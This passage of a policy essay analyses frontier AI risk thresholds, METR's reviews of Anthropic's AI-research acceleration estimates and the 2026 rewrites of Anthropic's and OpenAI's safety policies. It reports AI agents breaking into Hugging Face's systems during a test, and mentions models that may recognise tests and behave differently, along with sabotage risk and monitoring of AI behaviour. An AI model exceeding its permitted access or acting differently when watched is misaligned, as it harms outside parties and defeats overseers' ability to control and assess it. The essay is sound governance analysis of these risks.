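Even in the most cautious row, the acceptable total risk equals about 240 years of risk at 1 in 10,000 a year. But the calculation includes only the people making the choice. The acceptable risk would be lower if the calculation also included future generations or allowed for the possibility that a delay could make AI safer.

Economists have also calculated how much society should pay to avoid the risk. A later paper by Jones put it at 1 per cent or more of GDP a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at 10 per cent or more of consumption a year, even if the risk is at the very bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. The two results come from different models, but both imply far more spending on safety than at present.

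### Is a rough number better than none?

The best argument for publishing rough numbers is that they show where people disagree. When two executives call a risk "acceptable", one may mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million. If they have to estimate Righetti's six inputs, they may find that they agree about the biology and disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack. They can then look for evidence on that question.

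Rough numbers are also useful for comparisons. The surveyed experts thought safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. If both figures are ten times too high, the safeguards still remove about two-thirds of the risk. A company choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which one reduces the risk more.

Critics worry that such numbers give false precision. Koessler and colleagues warn that a calculation can give a company's favourable assumptions an "added veneer of plausibility". Righetti's range for the AI scenario starts at 0.15 per cent, the same as the central estimate without AI, so a company could quote only those two figures and say that AI added no risk.

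Agreement among estimates can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models from many developers gave similar estimates, while human experts disagreed much more. Of the models' estimates, 90 per cent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about the real risk.

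These are good reasons not to use a single figure as a pass mark, but they don't justify keeping estimates private. Publishing a range with its assumptions is less misleading than calling a risk "acceptable", which hides the same uncertainty. It would help if companies had to publish the full range and let outsiders change the inputs, as Righetti does with an online version of the model.

The effect of a binding limit would depend heavily on whether developers or regulators had the burden of proof. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, governments commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and companies must show that they meet it. If AI developers had to prove that a risk was below 5 in a million, the limit would amount to a ban on any system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If the regulator instead had to prove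 that the risk was higher, developers could release almost anything.

Some people would welcome the ban. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent. These figures are judgments, but anyone who believes them would see a limit of 1 in 10,000 as a reason to stop.

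A looser limit would be easier to apply, but people would still disagree about whether AI meets it. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add at most 0.7 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The AI scenario would exceed that limit by Righetti's central estimate, an increase of about 0.85 points, but not by the reviewers' median estimates, which put the increase at 0.5 points.

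## Can anyone tell when an AI system has crossed a capability threshold?

The main advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test for them, but some capabilities are almost as hard to measure as risks. In 2026, for example, Anthropic, METR and outside commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### The threshold for automated AI research

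AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before safeguards are ready. In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for this kind of AI. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it caused a "dramatic acceleration", fitting two average years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the higher threshold meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

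Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping the commitment to pause and considering research in other important fields as well as AI. It had revised the policy four more times by July, and the July version covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to measure.

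There are two ways to cross the July threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
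- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives an example of what "twice as fast" means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computation as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as useful, for a 9-fold gain overall. Two normal years then give an 81-fold gain, so progress at twice the normal rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

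The same arithmetic works for other rates. If progress is r times as fast as normal, the gain in a year is 9 to the power r:

| Rate compared with normal | Gain in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | 17-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold |

If computation still grows only 3-fold, better algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Tripling the pace of progress would take more than three times the research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments matter equally. In that model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace without extra computation takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase about four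 to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, when researchers will have used up the easier discoveries.

Anthropic's staff could therefore be several times as productive as before without meeting the threshold. This makes the threshold hard to check, because their own productivity is the easiest thing for them to observe.

### From a staff survey to "less than a factor of 2"

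By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring so high on its automated tests of research ability that the tests were no longer very informative. In that month's Risk Report, the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A small survey can easily miss a minority view. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could do a researcher's job, up to about 14 per cent of all staff might think so.

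METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. Even if every employee correctly answers that a model can't replace a researcher, the model may be helping researchers work several times as fast.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Participants in METR's early 2025 study overestimated how much AI reduced the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). Someone making an error that large may think AI has cut the time by 20 per cent when it has actually added 20 per cent. METR still considers surveys useful alongside other evidence, but they are a weak basis for concluding that a system has not crossed a threshold.

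METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. The lack of reports is not very reassuring, since a company could automate its research without telling anyone. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

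METR had recommended using more *leading indicators*, signs of acceleration that appear before finished models do. Anthropic's next report, in August, used them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

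In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

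In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a reader who sees "less than a factor of 2" can't tell whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 would be a reason to think the company may already have crossed the threshold.

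METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Almost four months had passed by the time METR published its view. If the pace of progress really had doubled, that was equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace.

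### About twice as fast

On the same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data on training, computation and staffing. It also saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to test the unreleased models.

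Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one trend to the scores before late 2025 and another to those after it, and compared the slopes. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report these results:

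| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |

According to METR, most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is based on the main analysis alone, so it understates the uncertainty.

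The estimate also depends on which models an analyst can see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that it rose from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's autumn reports on a new model to about 1.7 in another, then to 1.9 when METR added more unreleased models. With only the public models, the data could reflect a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old speed. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders can't test those models.

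METR's interviews and polls were even harder to interpret. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold increase in labour from the simple model. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the match may be a coincidence, since METR had earlier found that people judge their own speed badly.

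### What caused the speed-up?

METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

With the 80 per cent figure, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how the policy is read, even if everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI has made progress only 1.67 times as fast. A strict reading requires twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, which here would be 2.4, so the threshold has not been crossed. A looser reading requires only that automation plausibly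 account for a substantial part of the doubling, and on that reading the threshold has been crossed.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that automation may not be why Anthropic's models began improving faster. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced *reasoning models*, which learn to work through problems step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's models sped up their rate of improvement by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year or so later.

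This explanation fits the idea that factors other than AI mattered most at first. METR would reply that AI has since become the main cause of the speed-up, because the gains from a one-off improvement in training should eventually run out. But OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024 without much help from coding agents, so a lasting speed-up doesn't prove that AI caused it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic could double its pace and still not meet the threshold, because automation would not have caused the doubling.

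Outsiders can't judge this dispute properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Even researchers who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

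News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Anthropic had set its threshold at exactly twice as fast, so a reader could easily conclude that METR had found that the threshold had been crossed.

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of them, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted parts.

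### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic announced its own conclusion in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold.

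Anthropic based this decision on the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

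These statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible because benchmark scores measure models that already exist. If Anthropic waited for several generations of scores to confirm a doubling, research would have been moving at the faster pace for months before it acted.

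But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. Other people therefore knew that Anthropic expected to double its pace, but could not see the basis for that expectation.

### How sure does the company have to be?

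The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be that the pace has doubled. The best estimate is that it has increased by a factor of about 1.9, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if the best estimate must reach 2, but it has if the threshold applies unless the company can rule out a doubling.

If the range covers 90 per cent of the possibilities, the chance that the true rate is at least 2 is about 40 per cent. Since the range extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, one can also work out how high the estimate would have to be under different rules:

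| Rule | Estimate at which the company must act | Result with an estimate of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless a rate of 2 can be ruled out | About 1.3 | Act |
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | 2 | Wait |
| Act only when a rate below 2 can be ruled out | About 3 | Wait |

A threshold of "twice as fast" could thus mean acting when the estimate reaches 1.3 or waiting until it reaches 3. In the policy's example, these estimates correspond to yearly gains of 17-fold and 729-fold. The choice between these rules makes far more difference than moving the threshold from 2 to, say, 1.8.

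Much better measurement would bring the rules closer together. An estimate of 1.9 can rule out a rate of 2 only if its uncertainty range extends no more than about 5 per cent above it, instead of 50 per cent or more. Benchmarks seem unlikely to improve that much soon.

The right rule depends on the consequences of acting too early, which means paying for safeguards the company doesn't need yet, and of acting too late, which means lacking safeguards it needs. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to start ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its important AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and seek outside review of its reports.

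These measures would be useful even at a rate of 1.7, so a false alarm would waste relatively little. That is a good argument for acting unless a crossing can be ruled out. The argument would be weaker if crossing the threshold triggered a long pause in development, because a false alarm would then waste a great deal.

### Biological safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic had already used the cautious rule for biological risk. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had ruled out the possibility that earlier models could significantly help people with basic technical training produce weapons capable of catastrophic harm, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

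The safeguards included *classifiers*, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic exempted some trusted users from the classifiers. Most people never ask for help with biological weapons, so classifiers that work well should affect few of them.

The precaution may have been premature, since Active Site's trial later found no sign that models from that time helped novices in the laboratory. But the trial was small, and to wait for its results, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or release the model unprotected. OpenAI followed a similar rule with Astra, and waiting for certainty would have left that model less protected for more than three weeks.

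However, a developer can't apply this rule indefinitely without better tests. As models improve and the tests become too easy, the developer can rule out less and less, until every new model triggers every precaution. The threshold no longer helps distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

### Models beyond the longest tests

METR has had trouble measuring capability with its own tests. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A good estimate requires some tasks that the model usually fails. If a model succeeds at nearly every task up to 30 hours long, METR can't tell whether its time horizon is 50 hours or 500.

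In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It thought so partly because the results fitted earlier trends, and partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure.

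By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a competition to train a small language model efficiently. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Company data can be more informative than a few outside tests, but an evaluator who depends on it has fewer ways to find out if the data is wrong or incomplete.

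In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from new, harder tasks. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation.

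At that speed, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If METR wanted 50 tasks of that length and had three people attempt each one to find out how long it takes, that would require about 40,000 hours of skilled work, or 20 years for one person. The resulting test might be too easy for new models within another few months.

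The tests also favour work that can be graded, and many research decisions, such as which experiment is worth running, have no agreed right answer to grade against. A model could have a very long time horizon on coding tasks and still be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers, or it could be better at open-ended research than existing tests show. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

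### What an uncertain threshold can still do

One argument for Anthropic's threshold is that it led people to look for a danger they might otherwise have ignored. Anthropic had to estimate how much AI was accelerating its research and explain whether the estimate was above 2. METR could then check the explanation, and it caught the miscounted survey answer in February and the vague "less than a factor of 2" in August. It would have had much less to criticise if Anthropic had promised only to monitor automation.

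Unlike the loose limits that Norwegian oil companies set for themselves, Anthropic's threshold was close enough to the actual pace of progress that an estimate of 1.4, 1.7 or 1.97 was informative. People disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold, but they could see that the company was close to it.

The threshold was only one reason for the scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. As Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps oversee the company could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Companies selling shares also have their own reasons to warn investors about risks. Zinner looked in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page for a separate announcement that the company had met the threshold, and found none.

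## Why did AI companies rewrite their commitments in 2026?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, mainly because it concluded that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework in August, after one unreleased model broke into another company's systems and Astra seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's rewrite removed a requirement, while OpenAI's changes so far have mostly added requirements. But both companies consider their rivals' models when judging risk, which could let the accepted level of risk rise without anyone deciding to raise it.

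### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. GovAI points out that this commitment always had an exception. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

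The second version of Anthropic's policy, from 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic also changed some of the requirements themselves. In October 2024 it decided that a model able to survive and copy itself without human help, at the level it had first set, would need more testing rather than ASL-3 safeguards. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic explained in its policy changelog that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing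 one. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same argument if the wider standard had been easy to meet.

### What replaced it

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
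|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
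| Having the opportunity to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly speeding up research | Pursue security projects, log AI development and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that nobody can use the models to cause a catastrophe, including leading states and the developer's own chief executive |

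Anthropic expected to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but for AI that automates research, it wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

The two columns differ most on security. The research organisation RAND has a scale for how well a developer protects its models from theft, and Level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to Level 4 for more capable models. Version 3 instead recommends it to the industry.

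Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for future models, having come to consider such lists "overly rigid". A developer would instead have to argue that its system was safe. This avoids committing a company to safeguards that later turn out to be useless, but somebody has to judge the argument. Anthropic acknowledged that developers might have very different ideas of what makes a good argument, and thought third parties should ultimately decide.

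Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but does not treat as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the total risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use, if those models could pose significant extra risks.

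### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix to version 3 sets out three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which the February text defined as models that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
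- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it must reduce risk at least as well as they do, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor. That situation is probably the most dangerous, and Anthropic had it in mind when it dropped the promise.

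The conditions also reverse Anthropic's usual approach to uncertainty. When it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter biological safeguards, it applied them. But under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Competitors often keep their unreleased models and security secret, so Anthropic will usually be unsure and won't have to delay. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

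### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do collectively. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

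Anthropic also explained in the announcement of version 3 that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

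Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND described its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

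Another reason, GovAI reports, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

These problems justify changing the policy, but most of them don't justify dropping the commitment to pause. Ambiguity can be a reason to take precautions, and Anthropic had treated it that way for biological risk. A company that can't build a safeguard can still keep a promise to pause if it lacks one. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends mostly on whether pausing while competitors continue would do more harm than good.

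### Does it help if only one developer pauses?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careless rival's have a 3 per cent chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent and that a paused developer adds no risk. The total then depends on how the rival responds:

| What happens | Rival's risk | Total risk |
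|---|---|---|
| Neither developer pauses | 3% | 4% |
| The careful one pauses, and the rival carries on as before | 3% | 3% |
| The careful one pauses, and the rival gains its customers and staff and expands | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| The careful one pauses, and the rival slows down because it faces less competition or a government steps in | 2% | 2% |

The pause backfires only if it increases the rival's risk by more than about a third, from 3 per cent to almost 4.

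The break-even point depends on how much of the total risk comes from the careful developer. If the rival's risk were 10 per cent, an increase to about 11 per cent would cancel out the benefit of the pause. If both developers had a risk of 3 per cent, the rival's would have to nearly double to cancel it out. Anthropic's old promise applied when the company couldn't make its models acceptably safe, so its share of the total risk might not have been small.

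How long the effects last also matters. Suppose the careful developer uses a one-year pause to cut its own yearly risk from 1 to 0.2 per cent, while the rival's risk rises to 4.5 per cent. If the rival's risk then returns to 3 per cent, the careful developer's safer models make up for the extra risk from the pause in less than a year. If the rival keeps its lead and its risk stays at 4.5 per cent, the total is about 4.7 per cent in every later year, compared with 4 per cent without the pause. Anthropic's worry about losing its influence on safety amounts to an argument that the higher risk would last.

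The argument is therefore coherent, but it depends on a prediction about competitors. Anthropic did not estimate how much faster they would go, or how likely a pause was to prompt a government to act.

Any developer can also use the same argument. If two companies each believe the other is careless, neither will pause, even if both would prefer that both pause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to help with this, but it applies only after those competitors have provided strong evidence of their safety. If they are waiting for the same evidence from Anthropic, neither side will pause.

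### Was the pause ever a real commitment?

A promise to pause matters most when a company would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when it has the strongest reason to withdraw the promise. Anthropic explained in February that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels". In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, so it had withdrawn its promise to pause less than a year before the promise might have applied. It isn't clear that the old policy would have required a pause in November, because the definitions had changed in the meantime.

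The old policy also covered a lower level of capability. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had promised to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that version 3 contains no such commitment, although the Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first reacted negatively to the change. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would also have been a much stronger public warning than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

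Williams and Freund viewed the change more favorably after comparing Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, but it believed it would then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to claim its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the most honest choice. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they noted that it had not weakened any existing safeguards.

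Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise that the company doesn't intend to follow, but this argument also partly supports the critics' point. Many people had understood the promise as binding, and, as GovAI observes, Anthropic didn't correct them. If the exception made the promise conditional all along, Anthropic received credit for a stronger commitment than it had made.

GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability. Neither promise depends on what competitors do, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify leaving them out. GovAI added that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

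Anthropic also decides for itself whether most of its conditions are met, including whether it has a significant lead, whether its competitors' safeguards are strong and whether it has met its goals. Version 3 requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to assess the conclusions, and Anthropic decides whether both are true. It plans to seek outside reviews more widely, and METR's criticism of its reports shows that such reviews can be useful even when the policy doesn't require them.

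### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had already allowed for careless competitors in April 2025, when it added to its policy the clause that lets it reduce its safeguards under certain conditions. Competitors can also affect its ordinary decisions, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argued more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

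OpenAI rewrote its framework because AI agents running one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September 2026 did not mention the competitor clause.

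The breach exposed a problem with relying on capability thresholds. A company has to recognise a dangerous ability before it applies the safeguards. The breach also happened before release, when OpenAI's protections were weaker, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

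In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI made automated monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or tests. If the monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

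This rule is easier to apply than the Critical threshold because staff only have to decide whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, not whether it can attack "many" well-defended systems. Almost any new frontier model will be at least as capable as Sol.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors. A competitor without such monitoring would not have to pay for that computation, which would put OpenAI at the sort of disadvantage that worried Anthropic. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage without waiting for other companies to do the same.

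OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The episode shows that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it was too short to test Anthropic's argument about a long pause. OpenAI could also solve much of the problem itself by isolating its systems and monitoring its models, whereas Anthropic worried about safeguards that no company could build alone.

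### What OpenAI has published since

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Instead, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the existing version and released the model.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

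OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company manages risk during research, internal use and public release. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California's and the EU's requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. Anthropic also keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore rewrite its voluntary commitments without necessarily changing what it tells regulators.

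OpenAI's proposed safety cases resemble the "strong arguments" in Anthropic's new policy. Both companies are moving from fixed lists of safeguards towards explaining why a particular system is safe. But OpenAI wants the explanation before training continues, whereas Anthropic promises to wait for one only if its conditions about competitors are met.

### How marginal risk can hide most of the danger

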